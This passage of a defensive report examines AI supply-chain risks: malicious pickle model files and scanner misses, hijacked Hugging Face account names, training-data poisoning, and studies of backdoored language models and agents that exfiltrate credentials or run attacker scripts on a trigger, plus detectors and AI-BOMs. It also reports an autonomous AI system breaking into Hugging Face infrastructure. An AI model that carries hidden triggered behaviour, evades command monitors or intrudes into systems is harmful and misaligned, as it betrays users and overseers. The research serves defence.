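In another test, the researchers used a plain pickle file, which every scanner could read, and varied which function it called, drawing on 133 they had found that could be used in an attack. Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89% of these functions, and the other three missed nearly all of them. The researchers also found nine errors in the scanning software, seven of which let a malicious file past all four scanners.

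The results show how scanners perform against a skilled opponent who has studied them, as of early 2025. The team reported its findings, and Protect AI upgraded its scanner in response. Ali and Case later tried newer versions of several tools on 25 files built from the same research. ModelScan caught 9, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19. They also tested the tools on the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face and on an older collection of real and artificial examples:

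| Scanner | Caught, of 41 malicious models from Hugging Face | Caught, of 84 malicious files in the older collection | False alarms on 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 |

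ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models means little because ModelShield found them in the first place. Its low score on the older collection understates its performance, since 23 of the 37 files it missed do nothing harmful when run, such as those that only print a message. For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 models from their survey and examined every alarm by hand. Eight of the 565 alarms were genuine, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight.

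So a company that ran all these scanners would investigate about 70 alarms for each malicious file, and few companies would keep that up for long. Hugging Face's own labels create a similar burden. Qin and colleagues found that 2,998 of 8,859 popular pickle files with a scan result, about a third, were labeled "caution". Only 21 were labeled "unsafe", and the team counts all 21 as harmless. Liu and colleagues warn that people who see so many needless warnings eventually stop reading them.

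Better scanners may reduce the problem. Qin and colleagues built one that follows how a file uses each function instead of checking only the function's name. On a benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, it caught all the malicious ones and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. They also built the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. Even at 0.7%, a company that scanned 10,000 models would get about 70 false alarms, compared with four or five malicious files if they were as common as Ali and Case found.

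### Flagged models in other people's software

A warning on the hub helps only if developers act on it. To investigate whether they do, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*) searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

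Developers had also used 136 of the models as the starting point for 419 adapted models. Another 68 appeared in repositories that publish ready-made packages, and 657 appeared in Spaces, the small public web applications on Hugging Face. Excluding test models, the most widely used flagged model classifies text as positive or negative, so it is the kind of model the utility's analyst might choose. It appears in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and only four of its 24 adapted versions have switched to safetensors.

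These numbers measure exposure, and the harm is probably far smaller. The list comes from automated scanning, which often raises false alarms, and the researchers did not run the models. The most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A model's name in a program also doesn't prove that anyone runs the program. However, the search may have missed some exposure because it could not cover private company code or programs that assemble a model's name while running.

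The second half of the study is more useful to a company writing its own rules. The researchers traced where each flagged model's name went in 1,156 non-test Python files, then used a program to find recurring patterns. Some developers passed the name straight to a loading function, while others stored it first or sent it through a function of their own. Some put the loading step behind a condition, but the condition only determined which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the machine. The code did not check a hash or verify the model's origin in any of the patterns.

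Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in one of five common frameworks, and judged 553 of them unsafe. Of these, 533 involved pickle-type risks. In 272 of the 533, the developer had used a loading function without a built-in safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. The figure of 261 may be too high. PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6, so code that leaves the setting out may be safe on a current version and unsafe on an old one. The new default probably protected more people than the warnings did, because they didn't have to do anything to benefit from it.

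### Names that strangers can take over

A model on Hugging Face is identified by its publisher's account name and its own name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". If the publisher deletes the account, a stranger can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that this worked against major cloud providers.

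Users are more likely to notice that a model is gone if its publisher deleted it than if the publisher moved it. Deletion breaks programs that request the model, so somebody will probably investigate. If the publisher moved the model to a new account, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. But if the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers it, the redirection ends. Programs that still use the old name then receive whatever model the stranger uploads under that name, with no interruption to alert users.

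Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers pick Hugging Face models from a catalogue. Saraf and Balassiano found models in both catalogues whose publishers' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name on Hugging Face, uploaded a model with hidden code and deployed it through the service, which gave them access to the machine that ran it. They then removed the code. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now checks its catalogue daily for abandoned models and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of public code projects that referred to account names anyone could register.

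A customer who chose one of these models from Google's catalogue may never have visited Hugging Face. Both Hugging Face and the publisher that had disappeared were fourth parties. Vetting Google would not have revealed the problem, because Google also relied on the name.

The remedy is to request a model by its exact revision as well as its name. Hugging Face stores each model in Git, which gives every saved version an identifier computed from its contents. A stranger can copy the account and model names but can't practically produce a different model with the same identifier, so a program that requests that identifier will get the original file or an error. The request has to use the identifier rather than a label such as "main", because labels can be moved to new content, as happened with Trivy's GitHub add-on in March.

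Pinning still leaves the utility without a model if the publisher deletes it. An internal registry solves this, because the utility keeps its own copy. Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying a model to trusted storage only after scanning and verifying it. They also recommend searching the company's code for model names, including in default settings and comments. Approving each model before copying it is essential, because a mirror that copies whatever the hub offers, as some companies run, would copy the stranger's model too.

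The registry also saves work. One person can examine a model, convert it from pickle to safetensors on an isolated machine, and record its revision, hash and test results. Everyone else can then use the approved copy without investigating the same alarms. A utility with a handful of models might need only a restricted folder and a spreadsheet.

### How much each fix achieves

Requiring safe formats is the easiest measure, and it prevents attacks that rely on pickle files. By Qin and colleagues' count, a ban on pickle would affect at most 9.3% of popular new repositories, some of which may also offer a safetensors copy. A ban would be harder to apply to older and specialised models. In March 2025, 21% of the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues studied had only pickle files.

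For those models, the restricted loader is the next best choice, but it can't open all of them. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15% had at least one model the loader would reject. Some library makers respond by switching it off for all their users. When Liu and colleagues reported two risky routes in NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, NVIDIA closed one but put off fixing the other for a year because it couldn't do so without making the program unusable. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out which functions to allow for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious files in their collection but also refused a fifth of the harmless ones.

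Scanners are free and catch careless attackers, so they are worth running on any remaining pickle files. But a clean result should not count as approval, because one of the real malware samples from spring 2026 used a disguise that Liu and colleagues had already published.

Of these measures, only isolation still helps when the others have failed. Both malware samples from that spring had to contact the attacker's server, which they could not have done from a machine with no outside connection. Running a model in isolation is less reliable as a test, because malicious code may do nothing until it receives a particular input. The utility should therefore keep the model isolated in daily use. This is practical for a program that only sorts emails, but harder for an assistant that must search records and call other services.

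A company that accepts only safetensors files still faces several risks. Some models have a design that the standard libraries don't include, so the publisher supplies Python code with the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, runs such code if a developer turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". Safetensors gives no protection against this code, which is in a separate file. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had turned the setting on for a flagged model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that few developers have adopted protections of this kind, because they worry about compatibility. A company that needs such a model should read the code, pin it to a revision and keep it in the registry with the weights.

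Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the same repository, and older software may still load it. The approved copy in a registry should therefore exclude the pickle file.

The libraries that load models can also have flaws. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found serious ones in libraries from NVIDIA and Salesforce, and both companies issued fixes. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes others in Keras and skops, two libraries that offer safer ways of loading models. Hugging Face's pickle scanner recognised none of the paper's test files. The defence against such flaws is to install security updates promptly. No file scanner can detect a backdoor trained into the weights, because the file then contains only ordinary numbers.

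The hub itself can also be compromised. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system, which Fortune (2026) links to OpenAI's models, broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials, although Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. A customer who relies on the hub for a model file, its hash and its safety label has no independent check on any of them, so a signature from the publisher is worth having. A company with an internal registry could also have compared the hub's files with hashes it had recorded before July, while its systems kept running on the approved copies.

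## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A model can have a safe file format and a valid signature from its publisher and still contain a behaviour planted by an attacker. Training turns examples into weights, so an attacker who can add examples to the training data can influence the weights without touching the finished file.

### How an attacker teaches a model

Suppose a water utility adapts its customer assistant using 20,000 old support conversations, and a contractor who prepares them poisons the data by adding 1,000 invented ones. In each invented conversation, the customer mentions a "blue valve cover" and the assistant replies that nothing is owed. The finished assistant might answer ordinary billing questions correctly but tell anyone who mentions a blue valve cover that their balance is zero. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when a certain trigger is present,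 is called a backdoor. The utility's testers would probably miss it because they have no reason to type the phrase.

An attacker can poison a language model's training data at two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to make it follow instructions or do a particular job. Fine-tuning data usually comes from staff, contractors or customers, so fewer people can tamper with it.

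### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption the attack gets harder as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

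The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The trigger was the word "sudo", according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. For the two smaller models, the team also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

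A successful attack made a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was much the same despite this roughly 22-fold difference, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

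Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they trained a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model further so that it switched from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the Llama backdoor worked.

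Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model, and it does little damage. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the finding does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. ExecutiveGov's statement that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size" overstates the result, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, although further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

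### More dangerous behaviours need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on its user's computer. When the agent encountered a folder path containing the word "anthropic", the backdoor made it download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker would not have to insert anything once the agent was in use. The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a fake note about a software change, which leaves a filter little to detect.

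The backdoor survived all the clean training. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted a success if any try produced the malicious command. When requests contained the trigger, the success rate was 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter agent, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent, and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

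However, this took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a string of rare characters hidden in material the agent reads. With 500,000 documents this version worked on 20% of requests, and with 2,500 it worked on 1.4%, again in 32 tries each. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. An attacker who can reach thousands of users might be satisfied with that rate, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable backdoor of this kind.

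In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data instead. Their agent behaved normally until the computer's date reached 2026. It then added a command that uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its written reply. Across 161 training runs with different mixtures of data, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common at about 1,000. Here too, the share of poisoned examples did not predict success. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often ran the malicious command without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to catch.

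Attackers need more poisoned examples to implant more difficult behaviours, but adding clean data does not make the poisoned examples less effective. Developers therefore cannot rely on the volume of their training data for protection.

### Getting poison into the training set

Malicious text planted on the web can poison a model only if it reaches the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a public website would do so. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the training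 data from about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would therefore have to target roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software.

The estimate is based on one published set of filters. The researchers did not post anything on real websites, where spam defences would block some comments. Some developers also use a model to rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish like that in the 250-document experiment, but kept about two thirds of planted false claims.

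They then trained models on comments that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap to 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the bias. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. A likely reason is that a general preference affects everyday answers, which fine-tuning changes, whereas clean examples never contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so the model has no chance to unlearn it.

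### Swapped datasets and what a hash can do

An older attack did not depend on poisoned data happening to get past filters. Some large datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and users download the data from those addresses. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that some of the domains on such lists had expired and that anyone could buy them cheaply. A buyer could then put different pictures or text at the old addresses, and anyone who downloaded the data later would receive them, even if the publisher had checked every item when making the list. Strangers can take over abandoned account names on Hugging Face in the same way.

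Including a hash of each item in the publisher's list prevents the swap, because the downloader can discard anything that has changed. A small drawback is that the downloader also loses harmless items, such as pictures a website has merely compressed again, since compression changes the hash.

The hash can't reveal tampering that happened before the publisher computed it. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text, according to Souly and colleagues. If somebody makes a false edit just before the publisher copies the page, the publisher computes the hash from the false version, and every later download will match it. A planted comment of the kind that Graf and colleagues studied would pass the hash check for the same reason.

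### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Inspecting the finished model can't always make up for unreliable training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that inspection can't find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it could use to sell approvals to applicants. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by making tiny changes to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

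One proof applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that the bank can submit applications and see the decisions but can't examine the model's workings. The dishonest company builds in a check for a digital signature, and the model reverses its decision only when small details of the application form a valid signature. Nobody can practically forge a signature without the key, so nobody without it can practically find even one application on which the backdoored model and the clean original disagree, however many they try. Even someone who obtained a few doctored applications couldn't make a new one.

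A bank that had the model's code and weights might notice the signature check. The other proof covers this case, but only for two simple training methods that start by drawing random numbers: random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The dishonest company follows the agreed method on the agreed data, but chooses random-looking numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Even if the bank examines the weights, the training data and the random numbers, it has no efficient way to tell whether the model has a backdoor.

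These results depend on assumptions about which problems computers can't solve quickly. The signature construction needs signatures that nobody can forge. The construction for random Fourier features needs certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to be hard. The construction for ReLU networks needs the "planted clique" problem to be hard, which involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Goldwasser and colleagues called these assumptions standard in 2022, but nobody has proved them. A fast solution to one of these problems would remove the guarantee for the backdoor built on it. Forgeable signatures would hardly reassure a buyer, though, because they would also make the signatures on software releases worthless.

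The theorem does not cover the training of large language models, and it shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. It also concerns a dishonest trainer, whereas an outsider who plants web pages can't choose the trainer's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think existing statistical methods would probably expose backdoors made by poisoning data alone.

A buyer therefore needs a good reason to trust whoever trained the model, even if an inspection finds nothing wrong. An honest list of the training data would not be enough either, because the white-box attack leaves the data unchanged. The buyer could supply the random numbers used in training, or the supplier could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, but producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Further training by the buyer may not help, since the signature-based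 backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how much the attacker will change the input.

### What detectors find in practice

Researchers have had some success detecting backdoors in language models, though their results depend heavily on test conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model trained to behave normally when the year was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. Given one prompt that triggered the backdoor and one that did not, a simple program that read the model's internal activity would rank the triggering prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But the program recognises a backdoor in use, so a buyer could not use it to check beforehand whether a model has one.

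Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* that their method caught 85% of backdoor responses with no false alarms. They tested it on one publicly known backdoored model, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on an unfamiliar one.

A buyer usually knows neither a backdoor's trigger nor the behaviour it causes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs neither. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with special formatting markers and searches the output for phrases that might be triggers. It then scores each phrase by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable.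 The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, because an incomplete trigger often activates the backdoor too.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes its false-positive rate as low. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss backdoors whose output varies, such as those that generate insecure code. It also needs the model's files, so a utility can't use it on a model it can access only through a vendor's service.

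*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor with a vaguer trigger, a user who sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used random sampling rather than Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning or tone is harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

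In the broadest comparison, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tried about 24,000 random word fragments plus the true trigger on a model and ranked each by how often it produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, and a buyer would have to guess it. Three automated trigger-search methods never found the true trigger, only phrases that made the model misbehave for unrelated reasons. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to make misbehave deserves suspicion.

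The rate of false alarms is also hard to estimate from small tests. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its method flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models because those two had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. A correction removed both false alarms and still caught the backdoored models in that test. For one of the three model families, though, the alarm threshold is based on a single clean model. Buyers rarely know the exact settings a supplier used, so such errors may be more common in practice.

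Detection is even weaker for someone who can only query the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed six backdoored models' answers back to them as new prompts. This exposed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds but found nothing on one of the six models. The method gave a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

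Evidence of poisoning outside experiments is much weaker than the evidence from experiments. ExecutiveGov cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* study of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. This is good evidence of an attempt and of some success in reaching users, but weak evidence of poisoned training, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page its model never trained on.

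Some opponents of AI also want to spoil training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes calls to flood the web with misleading material. It also describes Nightshade, which artists use to alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that make them harder for AI systems to learn from. These activists mostly want to make models worse in general, which differs from planting a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general damage depends on the poisoned share of the text. If ε is that share, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a vary with the model's size and stage of training. Its experiments used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do, so that the damage could be measured. A few hundred documents would therefore be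 unlikely to make a commercial model noticeably worse, even before the developer filters its data.

None of these cases involves a confirmed backdoor in a model that a company was using. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor gives its victims no reason to investigate. Malware in a model file, by contrast, has to run code that a scanner or network log can record.

### What a buyer can do

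A buyer can ask where the training data came from, who did the fine-tuning, and whether the developer checked downloaded items against hashes. A bill of materials can record some of the answers. The buyer can also ask how the developer handles text that anonymous visitors add to websites, such as comments, which Graf and colleagues suggest removing or filtering separately. These questions matter more for a rented model, because the customer can't run a scanner that needs the weights.

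The buyer should test the model under conditions like those in which it will be used. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 standard benchmarks and found nothing that distinguished their poisoned agents from clean ones, because benchmarks measure average behaviour and the trigger never appeared. But anyone who had set the test computer's clock to 2026 would have seen the malicious command. The utility could vary the date, the user's role and the location, and include its own name and typical folder paths, since Hu and colleagues showed that such details can be triggers. It should check what the model does as well as what it writes.

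A buyer with the weights can also raise the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choices are. At a high setting, the poisoned agents produced the upload command on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while a clean agent never did in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers knew which command to look for, whereas a buyer would need a general way to recognise suspicious commands.

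The utility has most control over the data it adds itself. For fine-tuning, it should record who supplied each conversation and limit how many can come from any one customer or contractor. Given the experimental results, a limit on the number is better than a limit on the percentage. Such a limit can't guarantee protection, because some behaviours need few examples. Souly and colleagues mention an attack that used about 100 examples to teach an older model to treat chosen words as negative. TechRadar argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more attractive targets than the big chatbots, since their systems often use narrower data with fewer checks.

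The help pages that the assistant searches need protection too, because a planted sentence can change its answers immediately, without any training. The utility should restrict who can edit these pages, and it should review changes and keep earlier versions. Staff can delete a bad page in minutes, whereas a poisoned model may need replacing.

If the assistant can run commands, the most dependable protection is to check each one before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small, fast program screens every command and a language model then compares the most suspicious ones with the user's request. The monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the malicious uploads used the same command, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks.

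Limits on access help here, as they do with malicious model files, because they don't depend on recognising an attack. An agent that couldn't read passwords or reach unapproved web addresses could not have carried out the harmful step in either of the 2026 agent experiments. Such limits would not help the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, because the harmful act there is an ordinary loan approval. The bank would need a person or a separately built system to check some of its approvals.

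## Bills of materials, signatures and the TanStack compromise

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting a model must rely partly on records of who made it and how. A bill of materials lists the parts, and a signed attestation describes how a supplier turned them into a finished file. On May 12, 2026, the G7 countries published guidance on bills of materials for AI. The day before, attackers had obtained genuine attestations for 84 malicious releases of popular web software.

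### What an AI-BOM records

*Software Bill of Materials for AI* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) sets out 50 fields in seven groups, which supplement the fields of an ordinary SBOM. CISA and its counterparts in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom issued it with the European Commission. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the ordinary fields in July.

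Ten fields describe the bill of materials itself, such as who wrote it and with what tool. Nine cover the AI system as a whole, including how data moves between its parts and to other companies' services. Thirteen describe each model, and ten describe each dataset. The remaining eight cover the software and hardware the system runs on, its security measures, and metrics such as uptime.

The guidance addresses both developers and deployers. It separates the bill's author from the model's producer, because they may be different organisations. The water utility could write a bill for a model that somebody else trained, but it would know much less about the model than the producer. Authors should enter "unknown" when the producer gives no version number, or when they can't compute the model file's hash because they have no access to the file, as is usually the case for customers who rent a model.

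The guidance is voluntary. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts it with parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, which bind companies once they take effect.

The table shows a shortened AI-BOM for an invented model. A contractor, Hallam Data, has fine-tuned the open model Basalt-8B on the utility's old support conversations.

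| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author | Hallam Data Ltd |
| SBOM timestamp and generation context | September 3, 2026; after build |
| Model name and version | Pipe Helper 1.2 |
| Model producer | Basalt Labs (pretraining); Hallam Data Ltd (fine-tuning) |
| Model description | Answers questions about bills and leaks; unreliable on tariffs before 2024; derived from Basalt-8B |
| Model hash value and algorithm | 7c1e…04ab; SHA-256 |
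| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning; link to training notes |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Support conversations, 2021 to 2025; private |
| Dataset provenance | Utility's call centre; Hallam Data removed names and duplicates |
| Dataset sensitivity | Personal data |
| Dataset hash | b93d…77f0 |
| Pretraining dataset | Unknown |
| Security controls | Filters on input and output |

If researchers find a flaw in Basalt-8B, the utility can search its bills for the name and learn within minutes that its assistant depends on that model. The bill gives less protection against a dishonest contractor. If somebody at Hallam Data added invented conversations about a blue valve cover, the dataset hash would cover those too, and nothing in the table would look wrong. Several fields also accept a link to outside documentation, so a supplier can fill in the training row with a link to a page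 that explains very little.

The working group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not sufficient protection, and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. It also considered adding a field for how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help a customer estimate the damage a compromised agent could do. It left the field out, noting that jurisdictions may handle the matter differently.

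### How common AI-BOMs are

No one seems to have published a count of the suppliers that provide AI-BOMs, or a survey of how complete those bills are. Indirect evidence suggests that few suppliers provide them. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) judge in *AIBoMGen* that adoption of the AI versions of the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, remains limited. They cite a 2024 study in which only about half the respondents were familiar with SBOMs, which are older than AI-BOMs. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study that found that information about models' origins on Hugging Face was widely incomplete and rarely signed. Both studies predate the G7 guidance, so they can't show whether it has helped.

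The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes several years of accelerating discussion among security specialists, standards bodies and government agencies, so lack of interest doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Vandendriessche and colleagues blame immature tools, partly incompatible formats and the work of updating a bill of materials by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus add commercial reasons. A developer may have licensed its data on terms that forbid disclosure, or may fear that a full list of sources would expose it to lawsuits. A bank that spends millions with a supplier can demand a bill in the contract, but a small utility probably can't.

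### From a signature to an attestation

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard method for signing models. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, writes the hashes into a list and signs the list. The customer's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The signature needs to cover every file because a model usually has several, and an attacker could replace just the file that splits text into tokens without changing the hash of the weights.

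A publisher who doesn't want to guard a permanent key can use Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that login and expires within minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

A signature of this kind shows who approved a file, and an attestation adds a signed statement of how the file was made. Under in-toto, a common framework, each step in the process produces a signed record with hashes of its input and output files. A separate document, called a layout, lists the required steps and who may sign for each. The customer can then check that the files leaving one step are the same as those entering the next.

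SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust such records for ordinary software. At Build Level 2, a hosted service such as GitHub runs the build and signs the record. Build Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and from reaching the signing key.

When a developer merges a change on GitHub, GitHub starts a temporary machine to run the project's release workflow. The workflow obtains a short-lived token that identifies the project and the workflow. The package store accepts this token in place of a password, the same arrangement LiteLLM adopted after March. Sigstore accepts the token as proof of identity and signs the attestation. Anyone who obtains the token before it expires can therefore publish a package and get a genuine attestation for it.

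### A platform that writes the bill itself

Publishers on Hugging Face decide what to write in their models' descriptions. AIBoMGen, a platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built at Ghent University, documents a model without relying on its developer to write the description. The developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform runs the training, then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. A customer can submit the bill to the platform to check its signature, or compare a model file with the recorded hash.

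The extra work took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. However, the test varied only the number of passes over the data, so the files stayed the same size. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights and training text would take much longer, though probably still a small part of the time needed to train a large model.

The platform is reliable because it restricts what developers can do. They can't run their own code, which could falsify the record, and the platform supports only two simple kinds of training in TensorFlow. Most companies that train language models would find it unusable. Other research projects run training inside secure hardware that signs its own record. This gives developers more freedom but ties them to particular chips.

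AIBoMGen also can't detect poisoned data that is in the right format, so it would hash and sign Hallam Data's invented conversations. Anyone who stole the platform's single signing key could forge bills of materials for any model. The record covers only training, not what happens when a customer deploys the model. Vandendriessche and colleagues present AIBoMGen as a proof of concept and don't intend it for production use.

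### Four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack four properties that conventional software supply chains provide. They call them verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

Verifiability means that an outsider can confirm that a model is what its producer claims. If an attacker takes over a company's training computers and plants a backdoor in a model, the company's own systems will sign the model and produce a valid attestation for it. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different hash, but the mismatch does not prove tampering because, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, no two training runs produce the same weights.

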